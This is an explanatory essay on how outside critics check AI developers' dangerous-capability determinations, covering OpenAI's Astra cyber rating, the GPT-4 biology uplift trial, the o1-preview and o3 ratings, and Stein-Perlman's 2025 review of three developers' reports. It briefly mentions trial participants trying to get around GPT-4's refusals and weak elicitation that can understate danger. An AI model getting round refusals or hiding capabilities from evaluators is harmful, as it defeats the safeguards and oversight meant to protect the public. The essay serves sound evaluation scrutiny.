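# Outside critiques of how AI developers decide what their models can do

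## What a capability determination claims and how outsiders can check it

Before an AI company releases a frontier model, one of its most advanced systems, it usually publishes a judgement on whether the model has become dangerous. On September 1, 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in the company's safety policy.

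A capability determination is a developer's published finding that a model does, does not or may cross a threshold. A threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Most determinations appear in a system card, the report of test results and safety conclusions that a developer publishes with a model.

The Astra announcement was a finding that the model does cross the threshold. In early August, OpenAI had written only that it could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A rule-out is a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so the developer need not apply the safeguards tied to it. Anthropic (2026) made one on February 10, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but it added that confident rule-outs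 were getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A mistaken rule-out leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards meant for it. Wrongly finding that a model has a dangerous capability also does harm, because the extra safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, including people who defend computer networks.

### The chain of inference

Developers can rarely test a dangerous capability directly, because no company will have volunteers grow a pathogen or let a model attack a real power grid. Instead, they start from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with the AI's help, and set a threshold based on it. They then choose a proxy test, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one, and run the model on it. They use the score to argue whether the model has reached the threshold.

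METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, wrote out several such chains in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. In one, the threat is an AI that can carry out damaging cyberattacks for no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The measurable version is a model that succeeds half the time on offensive security challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Somebody has to judge that success on these challenges is a fair stand-in for the threat. That judgment can be doubted, because a prepared challenge has a solution and usually no defender is fighting back.

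In Astra's case the first proxy test was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, so the test was saturated, meaning that scores were too high for it to show that a capability is absent. OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Finally, in assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks. This result comes close to the threshold itself, which concerns unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems. A developer can sometimes show that a capability is present by demonstrating it, but can't rule one out in the same way, because a model's failure may only mean that the testers did not draw out its full ability.

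A hypothetical example shows where the reasoning behind a rule-out can fail. Suppose a company worries that a lone person with a biology degree could grow a known pathogen with its model's help. It sets the threshold at "significant help" to such a person. Its proxy test is 200 written questions on why laboratory experiments fail. Human specialists average 60% on these questions, and the company uses that score as the expert baseline. The model gets 96 questions right, or 48%, and the company concludes that the model does not cross the threshold.

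The company's threat model may be wrong. If the more likely attacker is a trained team stuck on one difficult step, the company has studied the wrong people, and even a flawless test of them would not correct the mistake.

The threshold is also vague. "Significant help" refers to uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In a trial with a harmless microbe, for example, 2 in 100 novices might succeed without the model and 6 in 100 with it. The success rate has tripled, but 94 in 100 still fail even with the model. Two honest analysts could disagree about whether that help is "significant" enough to cross the threshold.

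The proxy test consists of written questions, but novices in a laboratory may fail because of clumsy handling that no text can fix. In that case, a high score would overstate the danger. A score could also understate the danger if the model is better at reading a photograph of a spoiled culture than at answering exam questions.

The score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose the model refused 30 of the 200 questions on safety grounds and the company marked those as wrong. On the 170 questions it did answer, it scored 56%. With a search tool and several attempts per question, it might reach 65% and overtake the specialists' 60%. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, though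 it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. The baseline can mislead too. If the specialists were answering questions outside their own fields, 60% is too low a bar, and a model score of 65% would be less impressive than it looks.

The conclusion does not follow even if every number is correct. The model did worse than specialists, but the threshold is about whether it helps novices, who might have scored 20%. A tutor who gets half the answers right could still help them a great deal. Critics of the first determinations, in 2024, reduced checking a rule-out test to two questions.

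### What a crossing triggers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies with capability thresholds or similar devices. Nearly all the disputed determinations come from three of them.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. A model at High needs security controls and, in the biological and cyber categories, safeguards against misuse before release. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI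 plans to release it, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Two of its thresholds concern help with known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical or biological weapons. The other two concern misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic has reworded some of the thresholds during 2026. For CB-1, the company commits to maintaining its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters that block dangerous exchanges and security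 against theft of the model. For CB-2, it extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. The other two thresholds mainly trigger monitoring, security projects and disclosure. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Older versions made firmer written commitments. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, they matched capability levels to ASLs, which were sets of required protections, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the next set in place in time. ASLs now describe only the protections Anthropic has today. The policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must argue how large the risks from all its current models are.

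Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this review comes before any external release and, for certain levels, before large internal rollouts. Version 3.1, the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation before a risk becomes critical. Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risks.

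### What outsiders have to work with

In all three cases, the company that built the model also runs the process that decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. Developers keep many of the questions private because publishing them could spread dangerous knowledge or let the answers get into future training data. The tested model also often differs from the public one. OpenAI aims to run its danger tests on a version that almost never refuses, while the public gets one trained to refuse, so an outsider who reran a test would be measuring the model's refusals as much as its ability. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on the developer's own account, which can change after publication. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), for example, has a log of later additions, including a note that the company had updated some of the alignment evaluations.

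These accounts tend to omit the information a sceptical reader would most want. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, from developers and from outside testers. Most described what the testers examined and how. Only seven gave any information about the testers' access and resources, and only three about how the testers were chosen or paid. Twelve mentioned the assumptions behind their tests, but none in any depth. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. The newest report in the sample dates from February 2025, so current system cards may score better.

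The gaps matter more because developers have an interest in favourable results, as Staufer and colleagues point out, and audits in other industries have been gamed. Finding that a model may have crossed a capability threshold can restrict a developer's work and use up computing power. After OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of the model with tools, and it estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI would have avoided at least some of this if it had ruled out the Critical level.

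Some people suspect the opposite, that companies call their models dangerous to advertise them, since a system that can break into hardened software must be very capable. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the Critical rating and the company's promotional line in the same launch story. That helps explain the suspicion, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI inflated the rating. The delays and restrictions would also be odd things to fake, though a cynic could see them as part of the advertising.

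Companies polish their results when they want a model to look strong. Lawrence Chan, a model evaluations researcher, gave an example in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). OpenAI had advertised a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test, using step-by-step prompting that it had not used for the rival models in the comparison. Tested in the same way as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. In a danger test, by contrast, weak prompting helps a developer conclude that its model lacks a dangerous capability. So it seems worth comparing how much effort a developer put into getting high scores for the launch announcement with how much it put in for the safety section of the system card.

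Most of the critics who do this kind of checking read only public documents. They can redo the statistics, ask whether the baseline fits the threshold, and compare a conclusion with the wording of the developer's own policy. A typical example is an online essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. One of the triggers for OpenAI's Critical level in that category is AI progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. The essay objects that about three years' worth of progress could occur before this trigger is met, and that OpenAI proposes to time a generation of improvement without defining the term. Anyone can calculate that three years of progress takes about seven months at five times the pace, so the essay's figure depends on how long "several months" is. The figure also doesn't cover the framework's earlier trigger, a superhuman research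 agent. The objection about the missing definition is stronger. But these critics cannot determine what a model is able to do from public documents alone. They can show that a rule-out is badly argued without showing that the model is dangerous, and unpublished evidence might fill the gap in the argument.

Other reviewers see non-public material under a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's policy, such reviewers receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their view within 30 days, including whether they disagree with the report's key claims and whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the only limit on what they publish is that they may not reveal confidential information. Unlike public critics, they can determine whether the hidden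 evidence supports the published conclusion, but readers, who cannot see that evidence, have to trust the reviewers' judgment.

Even the unredacted report is the developer's own account, so a reviewer needs the raw results or the model itself to find out whether the testers did their work well. OpenAI's framework provides for independent third-party testing when the company decides that a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic commits to a full external review only when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that outsiders could not judge its conclusions for themselves. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval.

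## The first disputes, 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 biology trial and the o1-preview rating

The argument over OpenAI's biology evidence began with a trial the company published on January 31, 2024, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The trial tested whether people could find out how to create a biological weapon more easily with GPT-4 and the internet than with the internet alone. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

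Each participant worked alone through five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 gave each answer up to 10 points each for accuracy (whether it had all the key steps), completeness (whether it had the necessary details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it. The biologists who were given GPT-4 had a research version that answers dangerous questions directly. The students who were given it had the public version, and OpenAI noticed that they spent some time trying to get around its refusals.

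Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than biologists without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. OpenAI saw no improvement in innovation, speed or perceived difficulty. None of the differences passed OpenAI's test for statistical significance, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. But it added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

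### The argument over the Bonferroni correction

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. When they run many tests, at least one is likely to meet this standard by chance. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would look significant would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

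The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI applied, deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If OpenAI counted all 50, each result needed a p-value below 0.1% to count as significant. The chance of at least one false alarm then falls to 1 − 0.999^50, just under 5%.

The correction makes real effects much harder to detect. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, a difference has to reach about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant at the uncorrected 5% threshold, and about 0.92 at the corrected 0.1% threshold. (OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement.) If GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation, a comparison of this size would detect that a little over half the time without the correction and about 8% of the time with it.

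Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction at all. He wrote that it exists to stop scientists from trying out many hypotheses and reporting the one that happens to work. OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis before it started, that access to the model makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would have been enough and, according to OpenAI's own footnote, would have found a significant improvement. Marcus thought OpenAI had underreported a significant result, though probably by accident.

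Marcus seems to be right on the main question. A correction for 50 comparisons suits a claim about one task, such as whether GPT-4 helps students with the acquisition stage, but not the claim most readers took from the trial, which was about whether the model helps at all.

In OpenAI's defense, it published the fact that Marcus used against it. It also warned that standard statistical methods guard against false positives, while a false negative may do far more harm in a test for danger, and it interpreted its own results as a sign that unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not named the tests it ran, but it had named them in an appendix. A single test of total accuracy is also valid only if the researchers chose it in advance. Picking total accuracy out of five measures after seeing the data is a milder form of the selective testing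 that the correction guards against. Marcus accepted this when he called for a larger follow-up with one preregistered test, which researchers commit to publicly before collecting any data.

Some of Marcus's other numbers are weaker. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, a level it treated as a cause for concern. Among the biologists, those with GPT-4 reached that level more often than those without it on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to getting tails on five coin flips in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the five results were not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the random split happened to put a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised all five results together.

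He also pointed out that 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the level on the formulation task, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and described those with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. If five of the 50 would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. This is also one striking comparison picked from ten, which is the situation the correction was designed for.

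Marcus made a stronger point when he said that a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. Such a result also does not show that the effect is "at most a mild uplift". To support that claim, OpenAI needed the upper end of a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data. The footnote allows a rough estimate. If it refers to the biologists' 0.88 points, the standard error was no more than about 0.52 points, because otherwise the difference would have missed significance even without the correction. The 95% interval then ends somewhere below 2 points. OpenAI could not have said whether a gain of nearly 2 points out of 10 was still mild, because by its own account it did not yet know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

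### Doubts about what the trial measured

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that even "at most a mild uplift" might be an overstatement, because OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything. OpenAI had listed this among its limitations. Walsh also objected that participants who missed an early step earned no accuracy points for later ones, so somebody who got everything else right could score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. OpenAI reasoned that a failure at a basic step would stop a real attempt. This scoring is sensible for judging whether a plan would work, but it can hide help that a model gives with later steps. Walsh's objection that the trial covered a single threat scenario does not fit OpenAI's description, in which each task concerned a different process and biological agent.

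Walsh compared the trial with one by the research institute RAND, which had asked 15 small teams to plan an attack and also found no significant benefit from chatbots. A team with a lot of experience using language models, which RAND added partway through, scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. This suggests that chance differences between the two groups in OpenAI's trial could matter a good deal, since each had only 25 people.

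One online commenter noticed that, without GPT-4, the biologists did not do notably better than the students. The students may have been unusually good, since OpenAI admitted that they were more educated than it had intended and had a median age of 25. General research skill may instead matter more on these tasks than a doctorate in biology, or the tasks may not have measured expertise well. In that last case, a small gain from GPT-4 would not be reassuring, because even a doctorate made little difference to the scores.

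### What "medium" meant for o1-preview

By September 2024, OpenAI had defined four risk levels for its models in the first version of its Preparedness Framework: low, medium, high and critical. In biology, a model counted as medium risk if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat, and as high risk if it would enable someone with only basic training, such as an introductory university course, to create one. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower.

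On September 12, OpenAI (2024) published a system card for o1-preview, an early version of a new series of models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI rated the model medium for biological threats, up from low for GPT-4o, the previous flagship model. The rating contains two findings, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other.

OpenAI based its medium rating of o1-preview on demonstrations. It asked 44 biologists to compare the model's answers to weapons-related questions with strong answers from human experts. The biologists preferred the model's answers for accuracy 72% of the time, and for how easily they could be carried out in a laboratory 74% of the time. Six biologists also used the model for a week, and all of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone.

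OpenAI ruled out a high rating for the model on the grounds that non-experts could not create a biological threat with its help, because doing so requires "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI had not yet tested this claim in a laboratory, and used written tests of laboratory knowledge as an early indicator.

### Righetti's two questions

Luca Righetti, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, reviewed these tests in the autumn of 2024. For each one, he asked whether the test was clearly easier than helping a novice and whether the model clearly failed it.

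A test can rule out a model's ability to coach a novice through laboratory work only if the test is easier than the coaching and the model fails it. Any model able to coach a novice should pass an easier test, so a model that fails presumably can't coach one. If the test is harder than coaching, a model might fail it and still be a useful coach. A pass gives no grounds for a rule-out, whatever the test's difficulty. Passing an easy test doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because the test leaves out much of what a coach has to do.

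Righetti applied the questions to three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI had run on a research version of o1-preview without the safety training and on a near-final version of the public model. For one test, OpenAI also gave a score for the final model. The specialists' scores in the table come from the organisation that built two of the tests, as Righetti reported them. OpenAI did not include these scores in the card.

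| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, research version | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, final | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 81% | about 79% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | not reported | 60% |

ProtocolQA, made by the research organisation FutureHouse, has 108 questions about laboratory procedures that contain deliberate mistakes or gaps. The model has to work out what went wrong. Righetti thought that this captured some of the tinkering that makes laboratory work hard, but that it was still on the easy side, especially as multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence for OpenAI, but the model did not fail. Righetti compared GPT-4o's score with the 74.5% scored by what he called the near-final model,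 which was actually the research version, and then noted that the final model had reached 81%. Specialists with access to Google scored about 79%. With 108 questions, the margin of error around 81% is roughly 7 points either way, so the gap between the model and the specialists is too small to show that either did better.

The Gryphon test is closer to the threat. Its questions cover tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers leave out, at all five stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI described the answers as obscure to anyone who had not worked in the field or tried the procedure. Righetti thought a clear failure on this test could be decent evidence too, though nobody outside could see the questions. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, though the difference was small, at 69.1% against 66.7%, and the near-final public version scored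 the same as GPT-4o. These scores don't show whether the model failed, because OpenAI gave no score for human experts. Righetti pointed out that well-known multiple-choice tests contain many faulty questions. In one of them, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. If Gryphon's test had similar flaws, a score of 69% might already match an expert's.

### The small sample in Cloning Scenarios

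Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between o1-preview and specialists. Each question describes a multi-step experiment in which biologists cut, copy and join pieces of DNA, then asks about the result, such as the length of the final strand. Specialists got 60% right, and random guessing would get 20%. Righetti observed that o1-preview's 39.4% was about halfway between the two.

The test is very small, however. Righetti gave the number of questions as 41, but OpenAI listed 33 in its card, and 13 right answers out of 33 is 39.4%. The 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 17 points either way for p = 0.394 and n = 33 (15 points if n = 41). The model's true score on this kind of question could therefore be anywhere from about 23% to 56%.

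That range runs from just above guessing to just below the specialists' 60%, so the model probably did worse than they did. But "halfway" is far too precise, because the model could be anywhere from 7% to 90% of the way from guessing to specialist level. The specialists' score also has a margin of error. If it too rests on about 33 independent answers, the 21-point gap has a margin of about 24 points and is not statistically significant. This was the one test on which OpenAI's model visibly fell short, but the results don't show how large the shortfall was and may not show that there was one.

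Four of the five model versions in OpenAI's chart scored exactly 39.4%, and Righetti wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. The small number of questions makes these ties less surprising, since each of the 33 questions is worth about 3 percentage points.

A larger sample would not have fixed the argument, because the test also does poorly on Righetti's other question. FutureHouse built it to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research. Specialists needed 10 minutes to an hour per question, using specialised software that o1-preview did not have. Some biological threats also don't involve cloning. A model could therefore fail these questions and still be able to tell a novice why a culture had died.

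Righetti also doubted that a model's score on its own is a good guide to how well a novice would do with its help. On an earlier set of long-form questions, he noted, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o raised novices' scores from 20–30% to 50–70%, but it later reported a score of around 0% for GPT-4o alone. He cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between.

He concluded that he couldn't tell from these tests whether o1-preview had reached the "high" risk level, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail for an outsider to check, which other companies often had not done. He had an interest in the matter, because his employer had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios.

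### Objections to the analysis

The creator of another laboratory test, BioLP-Bench, replied to Righetti that tests of supposedly the same skill gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o and an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-Bench. He suspected that the tests might not measure what people thought they did, and nobody knew why they diverged. Righetti had suggested that BioLP-Bench might simply be harder, but that alone would not explain why GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude on it. The creator added that the expert baselines weren't comparable, because he had used graduate students while FutureHouse had used scientists with doctorates.

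This objection weakens OpenAI's position more than Righetti's, since OpenAI relied on such tests for its conclusion. But it also makes Righetti's own check harder to apply, because nobody can say that a test is clearly easier than helping a novice without knowing which skill the test measures.

Another commenter thought gene cloning was not that hard and most of the troubleshooting was already on YouTube. If so, a model could match specialists on every test and still add little to what a novice can find without it. The two questions don't address this because they compare the model with specialists, not with a search engine. After its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI had similarly found more step-by-step instructions online than it expected, and suspected that the real obstacle was access to laboratories and expertise.

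The best argument for OpenAI's rating is that the obstacle is physical skill, so the rating never depended on the written tests. But that argument required evidence that a model can't teach laboratory skills through text, and in September 2024 OpenAI had offered none from a laboratory.

### What OpenAI changed in December

OpenAI released the full o1 model on December 5, 2024, with a new system card (OpenAI, 2024). It kept the rating at medium and repeated its sentence about hands-on laboratory skills. The evidence for the rating had changed quite a bit, and several changes match Righetti's complaints, though that does not show that he prompted them.

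OpenAI dropped Cloning Scenarios from its list of biology tests and added BioLP-Bench. It also published expert scores for the Gryphon test. The median expert got 57%, and the experts' consensus got 80%. All the models, including GPT-4o, had beaten the median expert, which largely confirmed Righetti's suspicion about the score that OpenAI had presented in September without a baseline. No model matched the consensus, but the median seems the more relevant comparison for this threshold, because advice as good as a typical expert's would already help a novice a lot.

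For ProtocolQA, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice answers with short written ones and gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score 57%, and every model scored below both. This failure was better documented than any in the September card. However, even a typical scientist in this group got fewer than half of the questions right, so the harder test made the models' failure clearer but less informative about whether they could help a novice.

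On BioLP-Bench, the o1 models scored 33–34% and o1-preview scored 36%, close to the published expert average of 38.4%. OpenAI accurately called these scores slightly below the baseline, but they are hardly a clear failure.

OpenAI also brought in outside specialists to see whether o1 could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios medium, 12 low and none high. These ratings support OpenAI's position on new weapons, but they don't settle whether a novice could reproduce a known one.

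Righetti's complaint that OpenAI had run most of its September tests on a near-final version of o1-preview also applied to o1. On ProtocolQA, the final o1-preview had scored 8 points higher than the near-final version. In December, OpenAI updated the o1-preview scores to those of the final model, but it tested a near-final version of o1. It reasoned that the later changes to o1 were small improvements in following instructions and formatting, so the earlier results still applied.

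The American and British government AI safety institutes had also tested o1 before its release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the American institute found it generally comparable to the best existing models on biology questions, with better scores when it could use bioinformatics tools. The British institute kept its biology findings private. The American comparison was independent, but it only measured o1 against other models, including o1-preview. Finding that o1 was about as capable as o1-preview could not show whether either model had crossed the threshold.

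### The laboratory study that came later

In July 2024, OpenAI announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which novices and experts would carry out harmless laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024). The company said its earlier written tests were not enough because performing a procedure with real samples may be much harder than writing down the steps. Two months later, it released o1-preview while the study was still in development and had no preliminary results.

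Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues published the results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* in December 2025, fifteen months after the release. They had recruited ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work and given them three days to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet, and the other five had the internet and ChatGPT running o1.

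On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in o1's favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had completed the steps. Chemical analysis then confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without it. The researchers had helped participants who got stuck, and they acknowledged that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, since most people managed it without AI. They said the results were consistent with uplift but too few to be statistically significant. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a July news item, went further and presented the findings as showing ways AI can improve novices' skills, for good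 or bad purposes.

So even the test that OpenAI was waiting for in September 2024 would have neither supported nor refuted its claim that models cannot replace hands-on skills. OpenAI may still have been right about o1-preview. In a much larger trial, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, newer models gave 153 novices no statistically significant advantage in completing the core tasks. But by the time the Los Alamos results appeared, OpenAI no longer treated a lack of hands-on skill as enough for a rule-out. NTI's *Risky Business* recounts that OpenAI had classified ChatGPT Agent, a later product that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology because of the risk that it could meaningfully help novices.

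## Conclusions without stated reasons: the June 2025 review of three developers' reports

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman checked recent reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whereas Righetti had checked one company's rating of one model. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their efforts to prevent catastrophes, such as testing models and protecting them from theft. He called the scores "largely judgment calls". The best of seven companies got 44% on testing models for danger. He was also building a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which covered only companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and the conclusions they drew from them. He wrote that some experts already knew companies were interpreting these tests badly, but that nobody else had written it up.

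*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on June 9, 2025, set out the review's main findings. It argued that companies often reported strong results and then concluded that the model was not dangerous, without explaining how the conclusion followed. It gave six examples, one on biology and one on cyberattacks for each developer. It also argued that weak elicitation had made many of the scores too low, which is a separate dispute. It left out tests of whether models misbehave of their own accord, because the companies did not base their safety claims on them.

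His complaint covers three faults. Sometimes the model did well on the tests that were supposed to show it lacked the capability, so the results point against the developer's conclusion. Sometimes the developer doesn't say what score on a test would indicate danger, so outsiders can't tell whether 60% is reassuring or worrying. And sometimes the developer doesn't say which combination of findings would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Even a developer that publishes a danger score for every test leaves this out if it doesn't say how many of those scores a model has to reach to change the conclusion.

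Test results that contradict a company's conclusion are a reason to doubt it, while failing to explain the conclusion or say what score would indicate danger only prevents outsiders from checking it. Comparing Stein-Perlman's cases with the companies' own reports suggests that his criticisms of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 in biology are the strongest, and that his criticisms of Gemini are mostly about missing information.

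| Determination | Do the results point the other way? | Did the developer define a danger score? | Did it say what would change its mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biology | Mostly | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Impossible to tell | No | Only in general terms |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology | On some tests | For most tests, with little explanation | No |
| OpenAI's Deep Research and o3, cyber | On some tests | No | Partly |
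| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | No | No | Only in general terms |
| Claude Opus 4, cyber | Possibly, on one key test | Not clearly | Not clearly |

### OpenAI's o3: "on the cusp"

OpenAI released o3, a successor to o1, on April 16, 2025, and determined that it did not reach the High threshold in any category. In biology, though, OpenAI (2025) wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, which would put them at High, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. It had used the same words in February in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web research tool built on an early version of o3.

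A company needs to know roughly where a capability threshold is to say that a model falls just short of it. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had not explained how it concluded that its model was just short of the threshold, what results would have changed that conclusion, or how it used test scores to estimate how much the model would help novices.

OpenAI reported four biology tests and described one, a set of long written questions on the stages of making a weapon, as close to saturation. Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. He was right about two of them. On 350 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, every model beat the average human score of 40%. On the Gryphon test of tacit knowledge, o3 scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, though it did not beat the experts'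 consensus.

He overstated the result on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Every version of o3 scored below the experts' consensus, which OpenAI now gave as 54%, and all but one scored below the median expert. The exception was a research version that answered dangerous questions and could browse the internet. OpenAI warned that online discussions of the questions might have helped it, but this version arguably matters most because it is closest to what an attacker would have after getting around the safeguards. o3's most capable set-up therefore did not clearly fail ProtocolQA, though OpenAI could have cited it as a test that o3 failed.

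These scores don't show that o3 was dangerous. GPT-4o had also beaten the average human on the virology questions, and OpenAI had rated its biology risk low. Either answering the questions is much easier than helping a novice, or the earlier rating was wrong, and a reader needs to know which. OpenAI did argue that o3's ability to help experts plan a known threat posed limited risk, because such experts already know a great deal. That argument doesn't apply to novices, the people the High threshold is about.

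OpenAI also described its test results as a lower bound on what the models could do. o3's scores put it just under the threshold, so if they are a minimum, the model's true ability could easily be over it. So Stein-Perlman's criticism holds up well here, despite his mistake about ProtocolQA.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: rising scores and no human comparison

A model reaches Google DeepMind's biology threshold if it can significantly assist a poorly resourced attacker in a way that substantially increases the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google found that the model did not reach the threshold because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages".

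Stein-Perlman complained that the only scores Google shared were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. He couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

Google did explain why it used multiple-choice tests. They cover knowledge that an attacker needs but that is not enough for an attack, so a model that can't answer them is less likely to be dangerous. This reasoning helps rule out a dangerous capability only if the model does badly. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the best previous Gemini model on every test, and without a human score for comparison, nobody can tell whether that still counts as doing badly. Specialists' scores had been public since 2024 for two of the six tests, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios.

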